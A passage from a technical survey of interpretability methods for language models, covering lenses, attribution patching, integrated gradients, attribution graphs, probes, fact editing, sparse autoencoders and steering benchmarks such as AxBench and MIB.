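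Ordinary derivatives often violate this. For a product $y = gu$, the sum is $2gu$, twice the output, so the R-lens halves it. For a normalisation $y = x/\lVert x\rVert$, the sum is 0, because making $x$ longer doesn't change $y$. Treating $\lVert x\rVert$ as a constant makes the sum equal $y$. The third change treats part of the feed-forward block's activation function as a constant in the same way.

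The resulting matrix no longer gives the true effect of a small change, but it reads early layers better. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens listed "Japan" at the token "sushi" by layer 2, while the J-lens did not list it until layer 14. Across several kinds of prompt, the R-lens found more intermediate concepts in every model except the smallest of each of the two types tested. In nearly all models, ablating the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept lowered accuracy on 30 two-hop questions more than ablating the J-lens direction did.

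These ablations don't directly confirm the early readings, because the researchers ablated directions at the second-to-last token of the prompt. In the sushi question that token is "originated", so the ablation doesn't test whether the model uses the "Japan" that appears at "sushi" in layer 2. Ablating the R-lens directions may also remove more of the activation, which could account for some of the extra damage.

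The J-lens can only show concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary. When Nanda's group tried it on Qwen, whose vocabulary contains many Chinese phrases, tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" appeared on ambiguous sentences. Steering against these tokens seemed to make the model worse at resolving the ambiguity. An English-only vocabulary would have had no single token for that phrase, even if the model processed the sentences in the same way.

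Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, introduce Concept Lens, which extends lenses to concepts with names longer than one token. In their example, a prompt describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model has to represent "black hole" before it can answer "event horizon", but the J-lens can show only "black". Concept Lens gives the model the prompt and this first token, and has it propose complete concepts. It then inserts each candidate into a fixed text that tells the model to remember the concept and continues with an unrelated fact about Paris. The activations during that fact, minus their usual average, give the candidate's vector. The method compares this vector with the original activation and ranks the candidate alongside ordinary tokens.

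On 2,400 prompts and five models, Concept Lens ranked the intended concept in the top ten in 36.6% of cases when it started from the J-lens and 54.5% when it started from the R-lens. An older method with a fixed list of 38,400 concepts reached 21.7%. Most failures occurred because Concept Lens didn't propose the intended concept as a candidate. When Gong and colleagues added that concept to the candidates, it reached the top ten at least 80% of the time. They acknowledge that a model may not represent every concept the prompts were meant to evoke, so some misses may not be errors.

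The vectors were tested by swapping them between paired prompts. A swap succeeded if the new answer entered the top ten and the old one left it. Swaps with J-lens vectors succeeded in 16 to 59% of trials, depending on the model, while swaps with random directions succeeded in fewer than 2%. Deleting the old concept without adding the new one rarely brought up the new answer, so the swaps did more than damage the old concept.

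The R-lens version found the right concept 15 to 24 percentage points more often in every model, but its swaps were hardly better, with differences between −2 and +6 points. The swap test supplies the right concept in advance, so being better at finding the concept doesn't help a lens on that test.

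## Attribution methods compared with interventions

Attribution methods score how much each component contributed to one chosen output on one input, whereas the Jacobian lens averages causal effects over many texts. Because attribution scores are meant to measure what affected the output, an intervention can show that they are wrong. A probe only detects whether a concept is present in the activation, so a correct detection remains correct even if the model doesn't use the concept.

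Researchers use attribution scores mainly because interventions take much more compute. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position, and patching each one requires a separate run of the model. Some attribution methods score all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass.

### The formulas

Patching measures a component's indirect effect on the output by replacing its activation $z$ with another value $z'$ and rerunning the network. The new value may be zero or come from a run on another prompt. The indirect effect is $\mathrm{IE} = m(z) - m(z')$, where $m$ is a measure of the output, such as the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's.

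The gradient $\nabla m(z)$ gives the change in the output per unit of a very small change in the activation. Attribution patching multiplies it by the size of the planned replacement, which gives a first-order estimate of the patch:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = (z - z')^\top \nabla m(z)$$

When $z'$ is zero, this is the older score called input times gradient. Integrated gradients uses the average gradient along the straight line from $z'$ to $z$. For the $j$-th number in the activation, the score is

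$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (z_j - z'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j}\big(z' + \alpha(z - z')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Direct logit attribution needs no derivatives. It is the logit lens applied to the output of one component instead of the whole residual stream. If component $c$ adds the vector $o_c$ to the stream, and $u_{\text{right}}$ and $u_{\text{wrong}}$ are the two answers' rows in the unembedding, then, leaving out the final rescaling,

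$$\mathrm{DLA}_c = (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}})^\top o_c$$

### When the gradient is close to zero

Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens, one of which holds the answer. The weight on that token is $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the difference between the two tokens' attention scores, and the head contributes $m = 4\sigma(s)$ to the answer's lead. On one prompt, $s = 8$, so the weight is 0.9997 and the head contributes almost 4. On another, $s = 0$, so the weight is one half.

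| Score for $s$ | Value |
|---|---|
| Gradient at $s = 8$ | 0.0013 |
| Attribution patching | 0.011 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.00 |
| Actual effect of patching in $s = 0$ | 2.00 |

Patching removes half of the head's contribution, but attribution patching predicts a loss less than a hundredth as large. The function is saturated at $s = 8$ because the head already attends almost entirely to one token, so a small change in the score has almost no effect. The gradient accurately predicts the effect of small changes, but the patch makes a large one. Integrated gradients gives the correct value because its path passes through the region where the attention weight does change.

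Saturation also causes errors in attribution patching on real models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared the method's estimates with the effects of actual patches in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. One prompt gave the city as Barcelona and asked for the country, and the patches came from a prompt about Beijing. Attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low, and many of these greatly changed the attention weights when replaced.

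Their fix recomputes the attention weights exactly after each replacement and uses the gradient only for the computation that follows the attention weights. In the example, the weight falls by 0.4997 and the gradient with respect to the weight is 4, which gives an estimate of 2.00. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

### Effects that cancel

Kramár and colleagues found a second way that gradient-based attribution can miss an important component. A component can raise the answer's logit directly and lower it through later layers. When these two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can hide most of the total. For example, if the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total falls to 0.01.

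The second repair blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. If the indirect effect runs through a single layer, blocking that layer gives a score of 1.00, which moves the component back up the ranking. Among the neurons this repair recovered, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. A third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect effects.

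The two repairs together make up AtP\*. The second matters less when researchers average over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. AtP\* still missed a small minority of the important components.

Researchers can easily catch components that attribution patching wrongly ranks high by patching those at the top of the list. But to find the components it wrongly ranks low, they would have to patch every component. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of the remaining components and compare the subsets that contain a given component with those that don't. They then use a statistical test to put an upper limit on how large a missed effect could be.

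This limit assumes that the components' effects roughly add up, which is false when one component compensates for changes to another. AtP\* also estimates the result of patching each component alone, so if self-repair hides a component's effect during patching, even a perfect estimate would miss it.

Integrated gradients is another fix. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) applied it to the connections between components to find circuits, the small subnetworks that carry out a task. A circuit is faithful if ablating every connection outside it doesn't change the model's behaviour on the task. The circuits found with integrated gradients were more faithful than those found with plain attribution patching, although both overlapped heavily with reference circuits found through interventions. Circuits can therefore share many components but differ in whether those components are enough to do the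 task. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared scores for individual components on twelve pairings of model and task. Integrated gradients beat input times gradient on all twelve, and using thirty steps along the integration path did no better than using ten.

### What adding up to the right total does not guarantee

Integrated gradients is complete, meaning that the scores of all the inputs sum to the difference between the output and its value at the baseline $z'$. SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's effect over combinations of the other inputs, is also complete. Both methods are linear in the limited sense that if the function is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

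These properties sound reassuring, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that they leave a basic question open. Take two functions of one input, with the baseline at 0 and the actual input at 2:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & x \le 1.5 \\ 6 - 2x & x > 1.5 \end{cases}$$

Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 2 at the current input, so any complete method gives the input a score of 2 in both cases. But raising the input slightly above 2 increases $f$ and decreases $g$. The score measures the total change in output from the baseline, so it doesn't show how the output responds to a small change near the current input.

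Their theorem makes this general. A user sees only the score of one input and must decide which of two behaviours the model has near the actual input. Let sensitivity and specificity be the rates at which the user correctly recognises the two behaviours, each taken over the worst-case model. For any complete and linear method,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

and tossing a coin does equally well. The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question and that the class of models is rich enough to include certain piecewise linear functions, as neural networks generally are.

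Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, since a worst-case result might not matter much in practice. On tabular data and images, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output. Plain gradients and other local methods could do better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The gradient is provably reliable only for small enough changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again.

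The theorem is about changes near the actual input, while an ablation moves all the way to the baseline. But completeness causes a related problem for ablations when components interact. Suppose two components both have the value 1, the baseline is 0, and the output is either $z_1 z_2$ or $\min(1, z_1 + z_2)$. Integrated gradients gives each component 0.5 in both networks. The first network needs both components, so removing either one reduces the output from 1 to 0. In the second, either component is enough, so removing one leaves the output at 1. The effects of the single ablations add up to 2 in the first network and 0 in the second, so they can't match scores that completeness requires to sum to 1.

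### Credit for an output that later layers erase

Direct logit attribution computes a component's contribution to the logit exactly rather than estimating it, because the logit is a sum of such contributions. However, another term in the sum may serve only to cancel that contribution.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found that later attention heads delete an earlier head's output in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model. One head in the first layer writes a vector to the residual stream, and the vector stays almost unchanged through the second layer. In the third layer, six of the eight heads write in the opposite direction and together remove about 91% of it. To check that these heads were responding to the vector, the researchers subtracted it from the heads' input. After the third layer's attention, 91% of the vector then remained,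 compared with 12% in a normal run. This is good evidence for the kind of deletion that Elhage and colleagues had only seen hints of.

Direct logit attribution scores the first head's output as if later heads had not erased any of it. Across ordinary text, the first head's score and the erasing heads' scores correlated at −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution on average.

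The researchers then wrote four prompts on which the head would get a high score. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model gives "bottom" a higher probability than "top". They replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, and its score hardly changed. The same test greatly changed the scores of the other top-scoring heads on these prompts. The first head apparently promotes "bottom" whatever its input, so it can't be the part of the model that processes the meaning of the sentence about the cupboard.

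An unchanging score doesn't by itself prove that the head has no effect, since a constant push towards "bottom" would also be an effect. The push is small because of the erasure. Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model. They recommend averaging over prompts with different answers and also patching the component.

Cancellation on a larger scale seems to be common. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) split the predicted token's logit into contributions from single neurons and attention channels in eighteen models. The contributions against the token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. A single prediction seems to depend on between 3,000 and 200,000 components when contributions are counted by absolute size, but on dozens when they are counted against the net.

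In the model Oskin studied most closely, 53 components supplied 90% of the net contribution to the prediction. But the opposing contributions were twenty times the net, so the supporting ones must have totaled about twenty-one times the net, and these 53 components supplied only about 4% of that total. Whether they "carry" the prediction therefore depends partly on how contributions are counted. Interventions give better evidence that a small set matters. Removing 13 components changed the prediction, while removing 13 random ones did not. Keeping just eight components at the final position, and setting every other neuron and attention channel there to zero, still produced the same token. Keeping eight random components never did so on 115 predictions.

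### Attribution graphs and the model they describe

An attribution graph extends these scores to whole chains of steps. *Circuit Tracing* introduced a method for building these graphs in which researchers first train a transcoder, a network that approximates the feed-forward blocks using a small number of active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can write to the output of that layer and every later one. The graph shows how strongly each feature influences the others and the final logit.

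If the source feature writes the vector $f_s$ at layer $s$, and the target feature reads along the direction $g$, the strength of the link is

$$a = \sum_s g^\top J_s f_s$$

where $J_s$ describes how a change at layer $s$ spreads to the place where the target reads. To compute $J_s$, researchers freeze the attention weights, the rescaling factors and the other non-linear parts at their values in the current run. Everything left is linear, so the links add up exactly, but only within the replacement network.

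The replacement may produce the same outputs in a different way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which produce the same sorted list through different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small logical network whose workings are known. The transcoder represented chains of several steps as sums of single steps.

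Training might encourage a transcoder to skip intermediate steps that the original model uses. Suppose one layer derives "Texas" from "Dallas", and a later layer derives "Austin" from "Texas". A single transcoder feature that detects "Dallas" could write "Texas" into the first layer's output and "Austin" into the later one's. This imitates both layers with fewer active features, which the training rewards. The attribution graph would then have no link from "Texas" to "Austin", even though swapping Texas for California in the original model would change the answer to Sacramento.

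Testing a graph on its replacement network can't reveal such errors, because the graph came from that network. *DifFRACT* (2026) therefore tested its graphs for the image generator FLUX.1 schnell on the original model. For 86 targets, it removed one source at a time and compared the change with the graph's prediction. It reports fidelity comparable to that of cross-layer transcoders on a language model in a similar test. This is encouraging for the links in the graphs, but a shortcut like the one through "Dallas" would show up only if the test also included pairs that the graph leaves unconnected.

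### Tracing a probe and an output separately

Attribution graphs usually trace the next token's logit. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) also traced a probe's score to show what makes a concept readable on a given prompt. They trained difference-of-means probes for toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and reasoning (questions that need several steps rather than simple recall). For each prompt, they built one graph for the probe's score and another for the next token. They then ablated the features that were only in the probe's graph, only in the next token's graph, or in both.

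These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, with 50 prompts per concept. Each cell gives the probe's score after the ablation and the share of prompts on which the top next token changed.

| Concept | Score before | Probe-only features removed | Output-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3; 0% | 101.8; 100% | 36.5; 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1; 0% | 28.7; 100% | 0.6; 30% |
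| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4; 0% | −20.9; 92% | −11.2; 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8; 25% | 41.8; 100% | 2.9; 67% |

Removing the output-only features changed the next token on 92 to 100% of prompts but barely changed the probe's score. For reasoning, the figure was 92% and the score moved by only 0.5. Removing the probe-only features mostly did the reverse. The pattern was similar in Llama-3.2-1B, except for truthfulness, where the probe barely worked.

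Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" depend on separate circuits, but their design makes some separation likely. If a concept influences the next token, the features responsible should appear in both graphs, so the probe-only set excludes them. For toxicity and truthfulness, removing these shared features lowered the probe's score more than removing the probe-only features did. The next word after a film review may also have little to do with whether the review is positive. A prompt that asks for the reviewer's opinion would better test whether the model uses sentiment.

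The flip rates of 92 to 100% should also be compared with rates for random features, especially because the output-only sets were 1.8 to 4.2 times as large as the probe-only sets. Any output-only features above the probe's layer can't affect the probe's score. The experiment does support the attribution itself, because the ablations largely confirmed how the graphs sorted features by target.

#### Forming and retaining a concept

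Palit and colleagues also note that a probe's high accuracy at a layer may only mean that the residual stream retains information from much earlier layers. To find where the model forms each concept, they chose the layer where the probe's average score on positive examples rises most steeply, among layers with near-peak accuracy. In Gemma, this was layer 22 for toxicity, 21 for sentiment, 15 for reasoning and 14 for truthfulness.

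The distinction is good, but the measure is less convincing. A probe's score also rises when activation vectors get longer, even if the share of the activation that represents the concept stays the same. For toxicity, the two features that best predicted the probe's score were in the first layer and responded to slurs and insults, which is hard to reconcile with the concept forming at layer 22. For truthfulness in Llama, the rule chose layer 1, where the probe was right 55% of the time. A steep rise may show where the model strengthens a concept along one direction, but interventions are still needed to test whether later layers use that direction.

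### Several methods on one task

*For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026) applied patching, logit attribution and probes to the same task, which makes the methods' results easier to compare. The model has to complete sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam" with "able" or "unable". Replacing "so" with "yet" reverses the answer, and so does replacing the verb with a negative one, as in "She breaks rules". The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

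The methods' results agree best at the last token. Probes predicted the answer well from most individual attention heads after layer 11, and close to perfectly from several heads in layers 13 and 14. Swapping the whole activation between a "so" sentence and a "yet" sentence began to reverse the answer around layer 15. In logit attribution, layer 15 was also one of the layers whose attention output pushed most clearly towards "able".

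At the word "so" or "yet", swaps in the early and middle layers changed the answer. Probes at that word did best in layers 8 to 16, though probes on a few heads did very well as early as layer 3. This agreement between swaps and probes is weaker evidence, because an early swap at that word does little more than change the word itself.

In logit attribution, by contrast, the attention outputs of layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 tended to push towards "unable" whichever answer was right. A layer that always favours one word can't distinguish between the answers through its direct effect on the logits. Such a layer resembles Janiak and colleagues' head, which has a constant preference for "bottom", and later layers may cancel its bias.

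Bhattacharyya and Wein conclude that the higher layers only pass on a finished decision, because swaps there no longer reverse the answer. Swaps could have this result if they replaced only the attention outputs, but not if they replaced the whole activation at the last token. The unembedding computes the answer from that activation alone, so swapping it after the top layer must produce the other sentence's answer.

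The study also used attribution patching with integrated gradients to list the 1,000 most important connections. Only 51% of the list stayed the same when the prompt included worked examples, and for negative verbs only 34% did. The model may use different connections with and without examples, or the attribution scores may be unstable. All of these results come from a small dataset, with 130 generated examples for training the probes and 30 for testing. With 1,024 heads to choose from, the near-perfect accuracy of a few probes could be partly due to chance.

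### Finding a fact and editing it

One might expect the best place to change a fact to be the place where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with causal tracing, which is itself an intervention. It adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in the city of", until the model can no longer answer "Seattle". It then restores one clean activation $v$ and measures how much of the answer comes back:

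$$\text{tracing effect} = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}, v) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by restoring the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers at once. They also edited each fact at several layers with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one feed-forward block. ROME originally edited an early-to-middle layer, chosen because tracing effects were largest there on average.

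For individual facts, the tracing effect barely helped predict how well an edit would work. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, edits worked slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects ($\rho = -0.13$).

These percentages are low partly because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those experiments, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

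The study refutes the assumption that the best place to edit a fact is where tracing locates it. It also weakens the common argument that a successful edit confirms where the fact was stored, which fits Makelov and colleagues' point that edits can create new pathways.

Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their finding is compatible with causal tracing as an account of where information about the subject passes through the network. They also note that tracing had correctly identified the subject's last token as a good position for edits. Tracing tests which activations can restore an answer after the input is damaged, while editing tests which weights can override the answer when the input is intact. When they made the editing task more like tracing, by training the model to give the right answer despite noise in the input, tracing effects predicted editing success slightly better. Even then,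 tracing effects added only about 3% to the explained variance, and always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

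## Sparse features and written descriptions of activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own dictionary of features from a model's activations, so it is not limited to concepts chosen in advance, as a probe is, or to vocabulary tokens, as a lens is. Newer tools describe an activation in whole sentences. Both are good at suggesting concepts nobody thought to look for, but their training does not require those concepts to affect the model's output.

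### What an SAE learns

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $z$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature contributes. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the training loss as

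$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_0$$

where $\lVert z\rVert_0$ is the number of active features and $\lambda$ is the price of each.

The model's output doesn't appear in this loss. Suppose an activation extends 3 units along a direction that later layers don't use, and 1 unit along another, at right angles to the first, that determines the answer. With $\lambda = 2$, a feature for the unused direction removes 9 from the squared error and adds 2 to the sparsity penalty, so including it lowers the loss. A feature for the other direction removes only 1 and also adds 2, so including it raises the loss. The best SAE therefore leaves out the direction the model uses. Because an SAE can miss such directions, careful experimenters add the leftover error $h - \hat h$ back in after changing a feature. Otherwise the intervention would also delete everything the SAE failed to learn.

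Jørgensen and Hansen compare an SAE's encoder to a filter and its decoder to a pattern, as Haufe and colleagues use those terms. An SAE can therefore read a concept along one direction and write it along another, which an ordinary probe can't do. However, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a decoder direction can match a true feature exactly while the encoder never activates it when the feature is present.

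Features also need labels, which a language model usually writes from the texts that activate each feature most strongly. A label therefore describes what the feature responds to and may be wrong about what the feature does.

### Features that respond and features that push

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured these two roles separately in Gemma 2 models. They first applied the logit lens to each feature's decoder direction and kept the top 20 tokens. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they boosted the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and computed

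$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

where $r$ and $p$ are the rank and probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with the boost minus $P$ without it.

Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. This pattern was reversed in the last third, and few features scored high on both. For example, a layer 8 feature that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero, and boosting it strongly made the model repeat "school". A layer 22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and boosting it moderately made the model write a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

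Arad and colleagues rightly count the second case as a failure of steering. But "school" is a likely word after "primary", so the model seems to have treated the feature as meaning that the previous word was "primary". A low output score shows that a feature doesn't promote its own name, though the model may still use the feature, just as it can use "spider" to answer "8".

Selecting features by output score clearly improves steering. Keeping only features with a score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in a generated text from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no difference. Some improvement was to be expected, since the score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens.

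#### Why activations alone can't settle it

Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour by checking which ones are active when it occurs. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that in general this evidence does not determine what an intervention will do. In one of their examples, two quantities are always equal in ordinary runs, so any score based on those runs must treat them alike. But the output depends only on the second quantity, so increasing the first does not change it.

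Guo and colleagues report a similar example, chosen after they saw the results, in which Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature ranked first by a statistical importance score barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, even though this ablation changed the activations only a quarter as much.

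Across four models, the researchers predicted the effect of ablating single features with attribution patching, which relies on the output's gradient, and with a regression of the answer's log-probability on the feature's strength at the last token. Where an ablation had any effect, attribution patching predicted its direction correctly in 91 to 97% of cases and the regression in 17 to 35%. The regression's score can fall below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers counted a prediction of no effect as wrong. The regression predicts no effect for every feature that is active only at earlier tokens. Such features made up most of the roughly 30% of selected features in GPT-2 and the Gemma models for which the regression missed an appreciable effect.

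The gradient also doesn't reliably predict the effects of strong steering. At five times a feature's highest observed activation, the actual effect per unit of steering differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for most features.

### Several readouts, one steering test

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested lenses, SAEs and probes with the same intervention. They treated each readout as an encoder that turns an activation into concept scores. For SAEs and lenses, they raised one score and converted the result back into an activation, using the SAE's decoder or an approximate inverse of the lens. For probes, they added the probe's direction to the activation. The ten concepts included "yoga", "coffee" and "San Francisco", and an intervention succeeded if the word or phrase appeared in the next 30 tokens.

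The logit lens and the tuned lens did best overall on the four models, with success rates of about 0.5 and 0.6 while the text remained roughly as coherent as usual. SAEs, probes and difference-of-means steering vectors needed much larger changes to the activation. The probes had all classified their test sentences with 100% accuracy, so accuracy did not predict how well they would steer. Telling the model to talk about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of these methods.

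The lenses' lead is weak evidence about whether the model uses the concepts they list. A lens direction for "yoga" is close to the direction that makes the model output "yoga", and the test counted those outputs. The circularity objection to the Jacobian lens therefore applies here too, and this test lacks the two-hop questions that help to answer it. Even when all the methods succeeded, the SAE directions were close to those of the probes and steering vectors but nearly at right angles to the lens directions, so there seem to be several ways to make a model mention yoga.

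#### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scored methods separately on detection and steering, for 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The detection score measures how well a method separates texts with the concept from texts without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For steering, a language model gave each output three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently, and the steering score is the harmonic mean of the three.

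| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Probes and differences of means detected concepts equally well, but differences of means steered more than twice as well. The distinction between filters and patterns predicts this result. ReFT-r1, a method introduced with the benchmark, trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to steer towards it, and it outperformed the other two methods.

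In the two SAE rows, choosing the feature that best detected the concept in labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. A high detection score doesn't require much information about the model, since a classifier that only counted how often each word appeared in a text, without using Gemma's activations, scored 0.914.

#### Later results for SAEs

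Arad and colleagues reran the steering test on Gemma 2 9B. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, a gain of 86%, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, a gain of 21%. They report a two- to threefold improvement, but that compares the filtered features with AxBench's published scores of 0.191 and 0.140, which their own unfiltered run had already beaten. The filter also drops every concept whose feature fails, which may include the one a user needs to steer towards. The averages for competing methods include all the concepts.

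Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels instead. They matched features to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts and kept the 50 best matches in each forum. In several forums, steering then worked about as well as the published result for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, though it still fell short of prompting. Leaving out Arad and colleagues' output score made only a modest difference, which surprised Jørgensen and Hansen because they were then choosing features purely by correlation. A likely explanation is that many of the original labels were poor. The tags may also be easier targets, since prompting improved with them too.

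So AxBench's low score for SAEs was partly due to how people chose and labelled the features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best choice for steering. It suggests adding related features, because an SAE can split one concept across several features.

### Locating circuits and variables

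Steering towards a topic tests whether a direction can influence the output, but not whether it has a particular role in a computation. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests for such a role in two ways, using tasks such as indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

#### Circuits

In the first track, a method ranks the connections between a model's components by importance. The researchers keep the top fraction $k$ as a circuit and replace everything outside it with activations from another input. With $m$ as the gap in logits between the right answer and the other input's answer, the circuit's faithfulness is

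$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}$$

One of the benchmark's two scores is the average distance of $f$ from 1 over all circuit sizes, $\int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$, so lower is better. Random rankings scored about 0.7. Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall, scoring between 0.00 and 0.22 depending on the task and model.

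One method in the comparison, information flow routes, keeps a connection if what one component writes closely resembles what the next one reads, without estimating the effect of any change. It did worse than random on 3 of 11 combinations of task and model. Exact patching, which measures every connection's effect exactly, didn't always do well either. On indirect object identification, it scored very well in GPT-2 (0.02) but much worse in Qwen 2.5 0.5B (0.49), where integrated gradients scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. It also changes one connection at a time, so it can miss what happens when many change together.

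#### Variables

The second track tests each method by swapping part of an activation between two prompts. For addition, the hypothesis is that the model computes whether to carry a one. If the base prompt is 17 + 25 and the source prompt is 30 + 47, which has no carry, replacing only the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. Each method supplies the axes for the swap, and its score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer. DAS learns its axes from this test. For the other methods, the researchers trained a mask to select the most useful neurons (here, the individual numbers in an activation), principal components or SAE features.

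These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B at each method's best layer:

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer among four choices | 91 | 73 | 74 | 65 | 68 |
| Continent of a city | 83 | 80 | 74 | 72 | 62 |
| Country of a city | 64 | 59 | 54 | 57 | 53 |
| Language of a city | 70 | 64 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
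| Carry in addition | 65 | 58 | 56 | 55 | 45 |

DAS had an advantage because it was trained for what the test measures. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fairer, since both used the same kind of mask, and it shows that the SAE didn't help. In Gemma 2 2B, SAE features and neurons scored within a point of each other on continent, language and carry, and SAE features did worse on everything else.

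No method found convincing evidence of a carry, and the results in Gemma were at chance. Mueller and colleagues say the models may not compute a carry at all, or may represent it in a form these methods can't isolate. The benchmark can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

#### Newer methods

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that each concept is one direction across the whole space. Their method divides the activations into regions, each with a centre and a few directions of local variation, and like an SAE it needs no labels. It beat SAE features on all eight combinations of task and model they tried. For a city's continent in Llama, it scored 81.6, about level with DAS, while SAE features scored 70.6. On multiple-choice questions it scored 70.5, well below DAS at 91.7. Steering with the region centres also worked better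 than steering with SAE features in most settings. Learning without labels is therefore not the only problem with SAEs, and a dictionary of single directions may also fit some concepts poorly.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark. One team's non-linear extension of DAS raised the best score for a city's country in Llama from 64 to 78, and a simpler version reached 79. On the carry, the simpler version scored 65, the same as DAS. The organisers warn that a flexible map may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, as Sutter and colleagues had shown.

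### Readouts that answer in sentences

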